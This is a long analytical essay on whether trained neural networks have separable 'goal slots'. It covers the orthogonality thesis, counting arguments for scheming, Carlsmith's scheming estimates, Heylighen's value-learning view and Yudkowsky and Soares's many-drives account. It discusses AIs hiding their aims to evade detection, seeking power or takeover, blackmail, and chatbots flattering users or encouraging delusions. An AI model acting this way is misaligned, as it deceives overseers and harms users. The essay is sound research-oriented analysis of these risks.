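Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer proposes that when one variable explains another, we should apply the principle only to the explanatory one. In Bertrand's puzzle, if we knew that someone had made the chord by choosing two endpoints, we would spread our probability evenly over the endpoints and get 1/3.

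A goal slot would fit Huemer's proposal well. If a network had a slot whose contents explained its behaviour, we could spread our probability over the possible contents rather than over possible behaviours. Counting goals would then be legitimate but counting ways to answer addition problems would not, so the parody would fail. Belrose and Pope don't accept the proposal, but they think people who worry about scheming implicitly rely on something like it, so they argue that goals don't explain behaviour in this way.

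They oppose what they call *goal realism*, the view that a system has an underlying goal that comes before its behaviour and explains it. Their own view, *goal reductionism*, is that talk about goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. In the workshop, a trained network might have learned hundreds of responses to particular situations, such as going to the splint bench when orders are waiting and reordering wire when stocks run low. We could sum these up by saying that it wants to supply patients. For a goal reductionist, there is no further fact about what it really wants, and if the network described itself as wanting to supply patients, it would only be summing up its own behaviour as we do.

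Belrose and Pope argue that behaviour is more basic than goals, partly because a goal can't change without changing what the system would do in some possible situation. But those possible situations include ones nobody has tested. Two networks could behave identically throughout training and differ only once they had the chance to seize power, which is what people who worry about scheming fear. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, also pointed out that a reductionist about goals can identify them with some mechanism inside the system rather than with behaviour.

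Belrose and Pope also answer an objection to the theory of natural selection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that it can't explain why frogs aim at flies and not at little black dots. Where the dots are nearly always flies, frogs with either aim eat equally well. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise fact about what a frog is aiming at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they were likely to meet. Gradient descent likewise only has to produce the right behavior, which is easier than instilling a precise goal.

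This answers Fodor better than it answers people who worry about AI, because an AI may later face situations unlike those in its training. A frog in a room painted with black dots would starve, whatever we think about the content of its goals. One commenter mentioned South Korea, where the fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman even though evolution had given people desires that used to produce large families. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns prevail in unfamiliar situations. They claim that we can study this by looking at behaviour in the training data, whereas speculation about a hidden goal can't be tested.

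### A hospital planner with an inner objective

Belrose and Pope also argue that even knowing a system's explicit inner goal might not be enough to predict what it will do. They imagine a hospital that uses an AI to plan operations. A language model proposes $N$ plans, and a classifier (a network trained to sort examples into categories) estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system then chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. Its code therefore contains an objective, which is to minimise the estimated risk of a lawsuit.

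If $N$ is 5, the system picks the safest-looking of five ordinary plans, so most of what it does depends on what the language model tends to propose, and the objective only adjusts those proposals. When $N$ is enormous, the classifier matters much more, but Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than creative or dangerous ways to prevent lawsuits. The classifier learned from records of past operations, so there is no reason to expect it to give its best score to a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery.

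The example shows that finding a scoring function inside a system isn't enough to identify its final goal. Wentworth largely agreed, although he expects training to push internal goals towards things that exist in the world. How widely the example applies depends on what a system scores. The hospital's classifier responds to how a plan reads, and its software would fail patients if the hospital never operated, even if nobody would call that scheming. A system that predicted and scored each plan's consequences, as the workshop program does, might well choose blackmail if it predicted that blackmail would work. Belrose and Pope concede that a real inner search is unlikely to resemble one round of random sampling, but they think the same dynamics would apply.

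### What a slot would cost

Belrose and Pope rely heavily on Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* for the claim that training won't produce a goal slot. Millidge starts from the amount of computation that planning requires. If the workshop program considers 10 options at each of 8 steps, it must compare 100 million sequences before it acts. A trained policy avoids this search. Millidge describes this as amortising planning, since the heavy computation happens during training and the network reuses the results. Those results suit only the goal the network was trained on.

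The same applies to what a system knows. A planner that might have to serve any goal needs information about everything that could matter to some goal. If developers train a whole network only on a reward for paperclips, it will learn about wire and forget, or never learn, which patients are waiting for splints. Nobody can recover that information from the weights later. Full separability therefore means storing a great deal of information that is useless for the present goal and giving up shortcuts that exploit one task's structure or recurring patterns.

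Millidge regards full separability as one end of a trade-off, and thinks that humans and powerful networks are both partly modular. He thinks the important question is how steep the trade-off becomes at high capability, because this could decide whether we end up with a few very general systems or many specialised ones.

His argument is most convincing for a network with one narrow task. Developers train language models to handle almost any request, so the models have already learned about paperclips, splints and much else. A commenter on Millidge's post suggested that such models have a limited kind of orthogonality, because they can pursue any goal that a person in the training data might plausibly have had. If so, these models are much easier to redirect than a network that has only ever made paperclips, though they still can't be redirected towards every goal.

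Several readers objected that this counts only against separability, since the orthogonality thesis requires only that each goal could have some system that pursues it, not that a single system could be given any goal. One reader added that a clever industrial control system could be dangerous even if nobody had made it by putting a control system's goal into another clever AI. Millidge accepted the objection and suggested that "well factoredness" might be a better name than orthogonality for what he was discussing.

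Another commenter noticed that the argument that some goals are harder to give a system than others doesn't show that AI is safe either. If goals close to the training task are easy to give it and distant ones are hard, a system trained to chat will be easy to direct towards friendly conversation and hard to direct towards seeking power. The reverse would be true of a system trained to win long strategic games.

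### Functions, programs and weights

Hubinger's main reply was that Belrose and Pope's parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights. Gradient descent adjusts weights, and many different settings compute the same function. He compared this to computer programs, where a short program has a great many longer versions that do the same thing, because a programmer can add comments that the computer ignores.

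Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, a rule for addition takes 100 bits, including an instruction to ignore whatever follows, and a table of the training answers takes 600 bits. The 900 bits after the addition rule can be anything, so $2^{900}$ programs add correctly. The 400 bits after the table determine the answers to all other problems, so $2^{400}$ programs overfit. The overfitting programs may compute up to $2^{400}$ different functions, while all the correct ones compute the same function. Counting functions therefore makes overfitting look almost certain, even though almost all of these programs add correctly.

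Hubinger agreed that nobody should count functions, and said his own arguments had always been about weights. One of the essay's authors replied by quoting the talk about Christ and Pascal, which seems to treat each way of specifying a goal as about equally likely. Another commenter otherwise thought the parody attacked a straw man, but conceded that "only one Christ" can't be literally true of weights, because many settings of the weights would produce the same Christ.

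Belrose also objected to the mathematics behind Hubinger's version, which gives short programs exponentially more probability than long ones. She considers this a substantial assumption about what is likely, unrelated to indifference. Hubinger replied that the weighting follows if we assume each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Even if he is right, this only shows how a count should work in principle. To answer the question about scheming, someone would have to estimate how much of the space of possible weights leads to it, and neither side did.

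In their essay, Belrose and Pope had already discussed the related argument that schemers might be simpler than honest networks because a schemer can have a very simple final goal. They replied that "simple" can mean several things, and that the known tendencies of neural networks count against scheming. For example, training favours functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with scheming.

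The argument resumed in a later exchange under the essay. The exchange mentions GPT-5, so it dates from August 2025 or later. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". He compared two specifications of an AI, one that reads "the goal is helpfulness" and a shorter one that stops after "the goal is". In the shorter one, whatever bits happen to be in memory would fill the gap and become the goal. If it takes 50 bits to specify helpfulness, only one random filling in $2^{50}$, or about a thousand trillion, would be helpful. Networks' success at addition is no evidence against this, because a schemer would also solve new problems correctly.

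Byrnes limited the claim to powerful AIs that already have the complicated skill of long-term deception. He agreed that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence for doom if we had other reasons to rule out scheming. His reply persuaded a reviewer to lower their rating of the essay from +9 to +1, though the reviewer still doubted that "many things fit the training data" can be a good argument when deep learning so often gives people what they wanted.

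The gap after "the goal is" looks a lot like a goal slot. If a network's behaviour comes from hundreds of learned responses, there may be no single gap for random bits to fill, and scrambling the weights would more likely break the network than give it a new goal. Byrnes's argument, as he states it, therefore supports Belrose and Pope's suspicion that the count of goals depends on a slot. Hubinger's version doesn't need a slot, because it could count settings of the weights that lead to scheming by any mechanism.

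### Whether training could produce a slot anyway

Wentworth thought that Belrose and Pope had refuted a common but mediocre counting argument, and that there was a better one. He suggested that goal slots could emerge for the same reason that networks generalise. A network that learns addition has found a compact rule that replaces a long list of answers. If training includes many kinds of problem, a network could learn a separate trick for each kind, or one search procedure that takes a description of any problem and looks for a solution. If the single procedure is more compact, more settings of the weights will implement it, and training should tend to find it.

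Wentworth calls this general-purpose search. The procedure can receive different problems, so the place that holds the problem is a kind of slot. He thinks people work this way, breaking a large, unfamiliar problem into smaller ones and using the same problem-solving ability on each. He also denies that end-to-end training implies a lack of parts, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they turned out to be very modular.

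Belrose answered that "modularity" was too vague to be useful, and that nobody had defined "search" precisely enough to show that compression during training would push a network towards it. She expects networks to be biased away from search, or only towards harmless kinds of it. Wentworth admitted that he had no rigorous definition of either term and that nobody could yet state the compression argument formally. He also tentatively doubted that general-purpose search is a compact solution for current kinds of network, which is one reason he expects most of the danger to come from future systems with a very different design.

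So even its main advocate here doesn't offer the compression argument as a prediction about present networks. The argument would also have to account for more than the search procedure. A person can look for a parking space and then fill in a tax return without changing what she ultimately cares about. Similarly, a network might have a slot for the current problem while its choice of problems depended on many scattered habits. Nobody could then give it a new final goal by overwriting a single location.

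### Which claims the view refutes

If Belrose, Pope and Millidge are right, separability holds for trained networks only to a limited degree, if at all. Design-space orthogonality is unaffected. A goal reductionist can say that a machine pursues paperclips if its behaviour fits that description, and nothing in the essay implies that such a machine is impossible.

If trained networks have no goal slot, training independence loses its most obvious support, because we can no longer picture training as filling that slot at random. Belrose and Pope also hold that a network's goals follow the patterns of behaviour in its training data, which gives some reason to think independence is false. But the lack of a slot isn't enough to show that independence is false, because two quantities can be uncorrelated even when the same weights determine both.

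The training gap is the hardest of the four to refute in this way. If counting arguments fail, people lose one reason to expect a gap, but they may have others. Belrose and Pope's 0.1% estimate covers only spontaneous scheming, and a system could understand people well yet openly pursue something else. It could do this without a goal slot if the habits it learned in training added up to something people don't want. Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness allows for this.

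## The view that training ties values to knowledge

Belrose and Pope's claim that goals follow the training data doesn't depend on their doubts about goal slots. In several other arguments, Belrose and others start from the same idea and conclude that values and knowledge are positively correlated, meaning that the more a system learns about what people value, the more likely it is to pursue it.

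A system without a goal slot won't necessarily have this correlation between values and knowledge, and a system with one can have it. Suppose the owners of the workshop program have it read thousands of letters from patients, then set $U$ to the patient approval it predicts from those letters. As the program understands patients better, its goal comes closer to what they want, but $U$ is still a single function that anyone could replace.

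### Skills that come with values

Belrose's claim that knowledge and skills are not value-neutral draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in an earlier debate about how suddenly AI might take off that the key component of intelligence is content. On this view, an intelligent system is mostly a huge stock of particular things it has learned, and a language model learned most of them from people who were trying to do something.

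In a manual on splinting a broken wrist, for example, a nurse explains how tightly to wind the bandage and tells the reader to check that the fingers stay warm and to loosen the splint if it hurts. A network that learns to continue text like this learns both the technique and the habit of treating pain as a reason to stop. Nobody has written a comparable library in which people sacrifice everything else to paperclips, so a developer who wanted a paperclip maximiser would have to invent the examples or design a reward to replace them.

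When Belrose made the argument on LessWrong, one commenter asked for an example of knowledge that isn't value-neutral, beyond the unsurprising point that the worth of information depends on what you want. For example, a locksmith's manual is more useful to a burglar than to a baker, but reading it doesn't turn anyone into a burglar. Belrose needs the stronger claim that acquiring the knowledge also instills some of the values. This is plausible for a network that learns by imitating people, since it learns what they do with their knowledge as well as the facts. It is less plausible for AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that another commenter raised. AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and the only value it needed was the rule for winning.

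A critic replied to Belrose that a shortage of data limits how competently a system pursues a goal, not whether it pursues it. Even the effect on competence may be small, because making a great many paperclips would mostly involve raising money, buying machines and negotiating with suppliers, and people have written about all of these at length. The data lacks examples of wanting paperclips above everything else. But the critic also agreed that it is harder to make an AI pursue a goal that is hard to specify with the available data, and so conceded the part of Belrose's argument that concerns training.

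The concession doesn't yet refute training independence, because a shortage of paperclip data might make unwanted goals rarer by the same amount whether a system understands people well or badly. For value knowledge to make a difference, whatever teaches a system about people must also steer it towards what they want. Supporters of the view think human text does both, because people wrote nearly all of it and their values are everywhere in it. But those values include greed, revenge and the wish to win by any means. The argument therefore gives us good reason to expect a language model to have recognisably human goals, but much weaker reason to expect it to have the ones we'd choose.

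*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* suggests a more practical approach, which is to pick a goal and ask whether anyone could realistically create a general intelligence that has it, rather than assume that a general intelligence exists and ask what it would want. Training data would probably make "help the person asking" easier to instil than "count the sand on Boracay". But a shortage of examples can make good goals difficult to instil too. Data might help less with "treat people well when you are far more powerful than all of them", because nobody has records of a being in that position behaving well.

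### Facts and norms from the same text

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a more detailed case in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026). A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from the continuations to which it assigns a high probability. It learns which continuations are probable by predicting the next words in billions of human documents. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Heylighen argues that both stages favour answers that are factually correct and acceptable to readers. His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". A model will very likely continue it with something like "morally wrong", and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport".

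He thinks that no real-world intelligence could do without values of this sort, because of what AI researchers call the frame problem. An agent that tried to consider everything that might matter would never finish. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

sequences to consider. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take any of $10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$ forms. Animals avoid this explosion because their values act as filters and direct their attention to food and danger. Heylighen thinks language models avoid it in a similar way, with filters they have learned from us.

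Heylighen then applies this to the paperclip maximiser. He imagines someone asking a language model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, where the model is capable enough to discover molecular techniques that could turn living tissue into paperclips. He is confident that it would still never propose feeding people into the factory, because the idea is so alien to everything in its training. Bostrom's machine takes any step that leads to more paperclips, whereas on Heylighen's account the model takes only steps that seem plausible in context, and its sense of what is plausible already includes much of ordinary morality.

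The frame problem shows that a capable agent needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but it doesn't show that this filter has to contain human morality. AlphaZero didn't need to examine $10^{88}$ sequences either, because it had learned from its own games which positions were promising. Heylighen would probably answer that chess is a closed world, and that to act in an open world a system needs knowledge that people collected over thousands of years. If so, his argument depends on the data and has the same limits as Belrose's.

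He also argues that an AI bent on making paperclips would have to foresee every possible obstacle, from termites to meteorites, and that no amount of computing power would be enough. But an agent can be dangerous without foreseeing every obstacle, as burglars are.

This argument is in tension with another of Heylighen's claims, that language models have no goals of their own and take them from whoever writes the prompt. If a single model will work towards whatever its user asks for, it has something quite like a goal slot, at least for the task in hand. He would answer that learned norms restrict what can go into the slot and how the model pursues it. The model's safety then depends on how well the norms hold when a user wants something bad. He acknowledges that people can get round the restrictions developers train into models, although he expects the restrictions to become more reliable.

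### From an improbable answer to a missing goal

Heylighen puts the probability of the human-flesh plan at "zero", except for what a model may have learned from commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. Internet training data presumably includes many of these. The probability can't literally be zero, because a standard language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, but "negligible" seems right for an ordinary request about a factory.

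Even so, it is the probability of an answer, and a final goal is something else. To infer that the model lacks the goal, we'd have to assume that a model with the goal would have announced it. We can put this as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{acceptable answer} \mid \text{model wants only paperclips})}{P(\text{acceptable answer} \mid \text{model cares about people})}$$

If a system that wants only paperclips understands people badly, it may well reveal its horrible plan, so an acceptable answer is good evidence that a system does not have that goal. If it understands people well, it knows how they would react and keeps the plan to itself. It is then about as likely to give an acceptable answer as a system without that goal, so the answer is almost no evidence at all. This makes it hard to establish a link between knowledge and values by reading answers, because the answers become less informative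 as the system's knowledge of human values improves.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the general problem in its behavioral selection model. Training favours whatever motivations lead to the behaviour it selects for, and quite different motivations can lead to the same behaviour. So when developers select for answers that are both correct and acceptable, they don't select one particular reason for giving them.

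The same difficulty affects Heylighen's evidence that models improve at moral reasoning as they improve at reasoning in general. He reports that recent chatbots seem to have reached the top of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from pure self-interest to universal ethical principles. But a con artist could pass the same test without holding those principles, so the result is evidence only of value knowledge.

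Heylighen could better reply by asking where the hidden paperclip goal would come from. If a model picks each step of its reasoning because that step is plausible, and nothing in its training makes devotion to paperclips plausible, then it has no such goal to hide. This is a fair challenge to stories about bizarre goals, but it works much less well for familiar bad behaviour. In one of his own examples, an AI tries to help a user who is about to lose their job by digging up incriminating evidence to blackmail the boss. Heylighen thinks developers can prevent obvious cases like this by training the model to refuse. But if choosing plausible steps already ruled out unethical ones, developers would have nothing to prevent. Blackmail is a plausible step because people do it and write about it. The paperclip plan is an unusually easy case for him because it is both wicked and absurd, and perhaps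 only the absurdity makes it so improbable.

If Heylighen is right about how models learn, training independence is probably false for language models, and we should worry less about AI systems with arbitrary goals, such as counting grains of sand. His argument puts no upper limit on the training gap.

### Values that help a learner

A different argument, from a recent LessWrong post, is that the architectures in use do not serve every goal equally well, though some other architecture might. Suppose we want to train an agent to beat the video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make better and better tools. Rewarding the agent only for beating the game fails in practice, presumably because a beginner almost never wins and so gets almost nothing to learn from. An agent rewarded for exploring and finding new resources is much more likely to win, even though its reward was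 for something else.

The post concludes that reinforcement learning is not an orthogonal architecture, because some reward functions produce far more capable agents than others. Evolution may have faced a similar problem. Humans mostly care about food, sex, friends and children, although an animal that cared directly about spreading its genes would seem ideal. Perhaps the goals humans have are easier to act on day to day. The post proposes that almost every architecture has some "especially smart values" that help agents with those values become capable.

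This argument doesn't refute design-space orthogonality, since Arbital's version doesn't require every design to suit every goal equally well, and the post accepts that some architecture might be orthogonal. The argument is more interesting when applied to training, but it moves rather quickly from rewards to goals. The Minecraft example shows that some rewards teach better than others, but not whether an agent rewarded for exploring ends up exploring for its own sake.

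If it does, the result isn't comforting, because the values that helped the agent learn were curiosity and an appetite for resources, and neither depends on knowing or caring what people value. The developers also got their capable agent by rewarding something other than what they wanted. So the example counts against the idea that goals are independent of ability, but gives some support to the training gap.

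An agent's environment could favour gentler values. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* considers an agent that has only ever known the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and each can punish the other for earlier cheating. The commenter suggests that agents in that world would converge on valuing cooperation. It then seems more useful to ask how probable a set of values is, given the conditions in which an agent developed, than to ask whether values and intelligence are independent in general. But an agent may cooperate only because it expects punishment, and stop when it meets someone too weak to punish it.

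### What competition would favour

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* adds that values would converge on the pursuit of more intelligence for its own sake, and it expects a paperclip maximiser to lose to rivals with this value. The essay takes its wider theory from the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that self-preservation, acquiring resources and becoming more capable start out as means and become ends under selection. Its main human example is an evolved urge to explore the next valley, which has grown into a project to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. If intelligence has changed our inherited drives that much, the author doubts that a superintelligence would keep a goal as rigid as a bacterium's pursuit of sugar.

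Many replies questioned whether this was an argument against the orthogonality thesis. One commenter read the strong form of the thesis as a claim about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, and thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others. That reading of Yudkowsky's thesis is right, but it leaves open how competition would affect trained systems.

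Others doubted that competition favours intelligence so consistently. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and imagined huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs beating a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Another critic observed that thinking uses energy, so competition should eliminate any intelligence that uses more than it helps gain. In the worst case, the winners would be self-copying probes just clever enough to spread through space and consume whatever they find. Someone replied that thinking brings in resources as well as using them, and that the species that thinks most has taken most of Earth's resources. These examples don't settle whether competition would favour intelligence in the long run.

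The essay also assumes that a reflective machine would notice that its goal was an accident of training. One reader expected Yudkowsky to answer that the machine would notice and not care, just as people still love their children even though they know that evolution gave them their values by accident.

I think the most damaging reply came from readers who agreed that it is hard to preserve a goal while one's understanding of the world changes. They pointed out that this is a standard reason to expect alignment to be difficult. If an AI loses a devotion to paperclips as it becomes more intelligent, it may lose a devotion to human welfare just as fast. Even in people, it is unclear how often learning changes goals. One commenter remarked that physics students don't usually change their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics, but another answered that losing faith in God can change a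 person's goals a great deal.

The essay lists findings that would count against the theory, including capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, and agents with narrow, rigid targets that regularly beat agents optimising for intelligence. But the theory ties goals to intelligence and success in competition, not to knowledge of what people value. Even if it is entirely correct, a system may be no more likely to care about what it knows people want.

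### Clustered goals and good goals

The goals a network can have may be tightly clustered without being good for humans. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* pictured the goals compatible with human survival as a thin curve through the space of all goals. An architecture that confines a network to a small part of that space helps us only if that part runs along the curve, since almost any sideways push takes the system off it. The commenter thought the prospects would be better if human values were a broad region instead of "a tiny golden thread".

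The region's breadth depends partly on what we ask for. In another discussion, someone remarked that murderous robots make poor translators, so training a model to translate should also remove any open tendency to attack its users. The same person thought training might well produce systems aligned enough not to exterminate us, but that near-perfect agreement with human values was close to impossible. Either outcome could count as success or failure in an argument about the training gap, depending on how strictly we define "what people value".

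Training could even tie better knowledge to worse goals. Heylighen argues that because people select AI systems for usefulness, the systems become submissive and eager to please, and he admits that this has harmed people. Chatbots have encouraged some users with delusions or suicidal thoughts. To flatter someone well, a system has to know what that person wants to hear, so if training rewards approval, the systems that understand people best might be the best flatterers. Training independence would then be false, because knowledge would predict goals quite well, but better knowledge would make the goals worse. Experiments can test which good and bad habits occur together, but an argument from shared data can't settle the question.

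Much therefore depends on the selection process. A second commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* imagined a slow period of development in which AIs don't deceive anyone and people delete the ones that misbehave, so the survivors become steadily friendlier. But if some AIs can hide their aims, deleting the ones that get caught will favour the ones that avoid detection. Heylighen worries that if agents can copy themselves without human help, selection would favour copying over usefulness, and agents that need electricity to reproduce might begin to compete with people for it.

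## The view that misaligned goals need no slot

If competition shaped an agent to copy itself, the agent wouldn't need a stored instruction to do so. Many separate habits could have the same effect, such as renting spare computers, keeping backups and avoiding users who might switch it off. Carlsmith thinks a system could come to pursue things we don't want in roughly this way, and so do Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They disagree about how dangerous such a system would be, but none of them thinks the danger depends on a goal slot.

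### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith calls a system's goal-directedness "clean" if its thinking divides into a goal and an engine that works towards that goal. It is "messy" if its pursuit of goals comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that each respond to particular circumstances. In a messy system, it is hard to tell which parts are final goals and which are means, beliefs or abilities. Carlsmith says the distinction isn't fully clear to him, and he treats it as a matter of degree.

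He places humans somewhere in the middle. People can often make a decent first attempt at an unfamiliar task once someone describes it to them, so they have some kind of general engine for reasoning about means and ends. But much of what they do doesn't come from that engine. Someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and then find they have already taken one. Someone else may follow the rule that honesty is the best policy without ever calculating whether it serves their goals.

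Carlsmith expects AI systems to be similarly mixed, because explicit reasoning helps a system cope with many kinds of environment, while rules of thumb are faster in a familiar one. A trader with good instincts for the bond market will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts might fail badly with cryptocurrencies. Since no system has unlimited time or experience, even AIs somewhat better than humans will probably rely on such shortcuts.

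He also thinks that messiness is quite compatible with worries about power-seeking, "witness, for example, humans". A politician might rise to the top through a love of applause, a good memory for favours and a habit of holding grudges, without ever planning to rule the country. The politician would have real power even if we couldn't agree on what they ultimately wanted. This comparison shows that a messy mind can seek power, but it doesn't show that most messy minds will. Language models lack our ancestors' long history of competing for status, although they are trained on a great deal of text about people who compete for it.

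Messiness matters more for how goals change. If a network had a goal slot, gradient descent could immediately redirect all of the network's capabilities by changing the slot's contents. Without one, turning an honest system into a schemer might mean changing heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention throughout the network. Carlsmith therefore doubts that a tiny adjustment to the weights would be enough. For the same reason, developers might not be able to fix a bad goal by changing one small part of a network.

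### Bob and Fred on the factory farm

When values and abilities mix, what people want affects how well they work. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and equally fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal welfare causes. Fred doesn't care about the animals or the money, but loves doing factory farm work as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith expects Fred to do the job better, because however hard Bob tried, he would probably push the animals into their cages less violently and be distracted by horror and disgust.

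If Bob had a goal slot, he could avoid this problem. The slot would contain "raise money for animals", his engine would calculate that he had to cage animals quickly to keep the job, and he would do it as quickly as Fred does. But Bob's compassion also affects where he looks, how hard he pushes and what he can bear to think about, so he can't set it aside for a shift.

Carlsmith uses the case to question the common assumption that a scheming AI, which only pretends to share its developers' goals, will do about as well in training as one that really shares them. If AIs are like Bob, pretending lowers their performance and training may favour the sincere ones. But he notes that people often perform well for ulterior reasons. Spies work in governments they despise, and some people take jobs at hedge funds to give their pay away.

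Scheming may also require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary good behaviour does. A chatbot could get much of its reward through learned tastes and rules of thumb. A schemer has to base its good behaviour on calculating that this will bring it power, and be ready to stop when it calculates otherwise. Carlsmith's extreme example is AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts to its opponents in ways that reliably lead to winning, but it would have to be much more goal-directed to win games only as a step towards gaining power after training.

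Carlsmith nonetheless took scheming seriously. *Scheming AIs* (2023), the full report containing the story of Bob and Fred, estimates its probability at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. This estimate assumes the model is already coherently goal-directed and understands its own situation, so anyone who doubts that training will produce coherent goals should give a lower overall figure. The report also mentions a difficulty for messy schemers. Training continues to adjust a schemer's weights even while it behaves perfectly, and if its goals are mixed with its abilities, improving its abilities may change its goals too.

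These are reasons to doubt that a messy system would successfully pretend, but they are little comfort if the system has no need to pretend, as Fred's case shows. Fred has no goal slot either, and his indifference to the animals is part of his skill, just as Bob's compassion is part of his clumsiness. Mixing values with abilities protects the animals only if the values are like Bob's, and if training rewards efficient caging, it will favour Fred.

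### An AI with many drives

Yudkowsky and Soares think a trained AI will have a complicated collection of drives that nobody chose and that together don't match what its developers wanted. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a network may have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it. Light tuning can make the same language model profess either virtue or vice. They compare these roles to masks and are mainly concerned with whatever machinery selects the mask. They say nobody knows how to grow an AI that robustly pursues one particular concept among those it has.

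The book illustrates how drives could form with a fictional AI called Sable. During training, Sable develops tendencies to seek knowledge and skill, probe the boundaries of every problem, and avoid wasting scarce resources. Training strengthens these tendencies because they help Sable solve problems. According to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, they are also the beginnings of preferences that nobody intended. Sable eventually seeks knowledge for reasons beyond the mathematics it is supposed to be working on, although nobody gave it the goal of acquiring knowledge.

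An AI's drives can also conflict. Chatbots have encouraged delusions in vulnerable users, and they sometimes make things up. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that these failures come from two separate drives that sometimes conflict. An AI able to rewrite itself might want to resolve the conflict. A person torn between spite and harmony may choose harmony because other parts of human nature favour it, but the AI would have to rely on its other drives, which might be just as strange. On this account, no master objective decides the outcome, so a complete list of the AI's present drives might not be enough to predict what it would pursue after reflecting on them.

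An AI with many drives can still have a goal slot. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants 200 different things, including an unhuman kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. It adds them all up into a score and chooses the action with the highest expected score. That AI could have a goal slot with a long formula in it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't expect the first superintelligence to work this way, and they use the example to show that a mind could plan well without human emotions.

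The number of drives matters for another reason. In a long essay reviewing the book's central argument, Carlsmith discusses its claim that an AI with a huge mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, so that a little more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each preference independently has a 1% chance of being open-ended. With 200 preferences, the chance that at least one is open-ended is

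$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

With five preferences, it is only about 5%. Even an AI with 200 might be safer than this calculation suggests, because preferences that come from the same training are probably not independent. If one is modest, the others may be too.

An AI with any open-ended preference would have a use for large amounts of infrastructure. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, also from the supplement, gives the example of factories, which would help an AI make diamonds, guard its own reward button or build computers to calculate pi. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can therefore predict some of what an AI would do without knowing its exact mixture of goals.

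Carlsmith questions two steps in this argument. He sees no strong reason to expect so many preferences, since an AI might instead care only about some odd stand-in for reward. And even if one of its preferences gave it a reason to seize power, the AI might have stronger reasons not to, such as an aversion to the actions involved or to the consequences of failing. Most people would like more money, for example, but few rob banks. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, in which case the slightest reason would be enough. He doubts this will be true of AIs at intermediate levels of capability.

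### Four combinations

A system's goals follow its value knowledge if a better understanding of what people value leads it to pursue those things more faithfully. This could be true or false of a system with or without a goal slot, so there are four possibilities.

| | Goals follow value knowledge | Goals do not follow value knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal slot** | A workshop program whose $U$ is its own prediction of what patients would approve of | A planner whose $U$ counts titanium cubes |
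| **No goal slot** | An assistant whose many habits all draw on its learned concept of honesty | A chatbot that encourages delusions although it can explain why nobody should |

If the workshop program wrongly believes that patients like their splints tight, correcting the belief immediately improves its aims. In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a mind that wanted only titanium cubes could eventually ace a written exam on ethics. Teaching the titanium planner more about ethics would improve its exam results but not its aims, so it would go on making cubes.

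Yudkowsky and Soares consider an honest assistant an unlikely result of training, and Carlsmith thinks they underrate the possibility. He points out that language models learn concepts like honesty and helpfulness from human text very early in training, so these concepts are available when later training shapes what the models do. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Carlsmith agrees that a system can understand a concept without being moved by it, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the system's motives.

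Carlsmith also argues that tangled or even alien motives might produce safe behaviour. Image classifiers process pictures somewhat differently from human vision, and specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool them. The classifiers can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. Similarly, if a tangle of strange drives produces the fairly good behaviour of current AI systems, a similar tangle might work in more powerful ones. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this in systems smarter than humans.

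The chatbot example comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who report that ChatGPT says people should not encourage someone in a psychotic state but then does so itself. This is decent evidence that a model's stated knowledge doesn't always control its behaviour. It is weaker evidence of an unwanted goal, because the model may sometimes fail to recognise that the user is psychotic, and in those cases better knowledge could correct its behaviour.

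### A learner that ignores the coin

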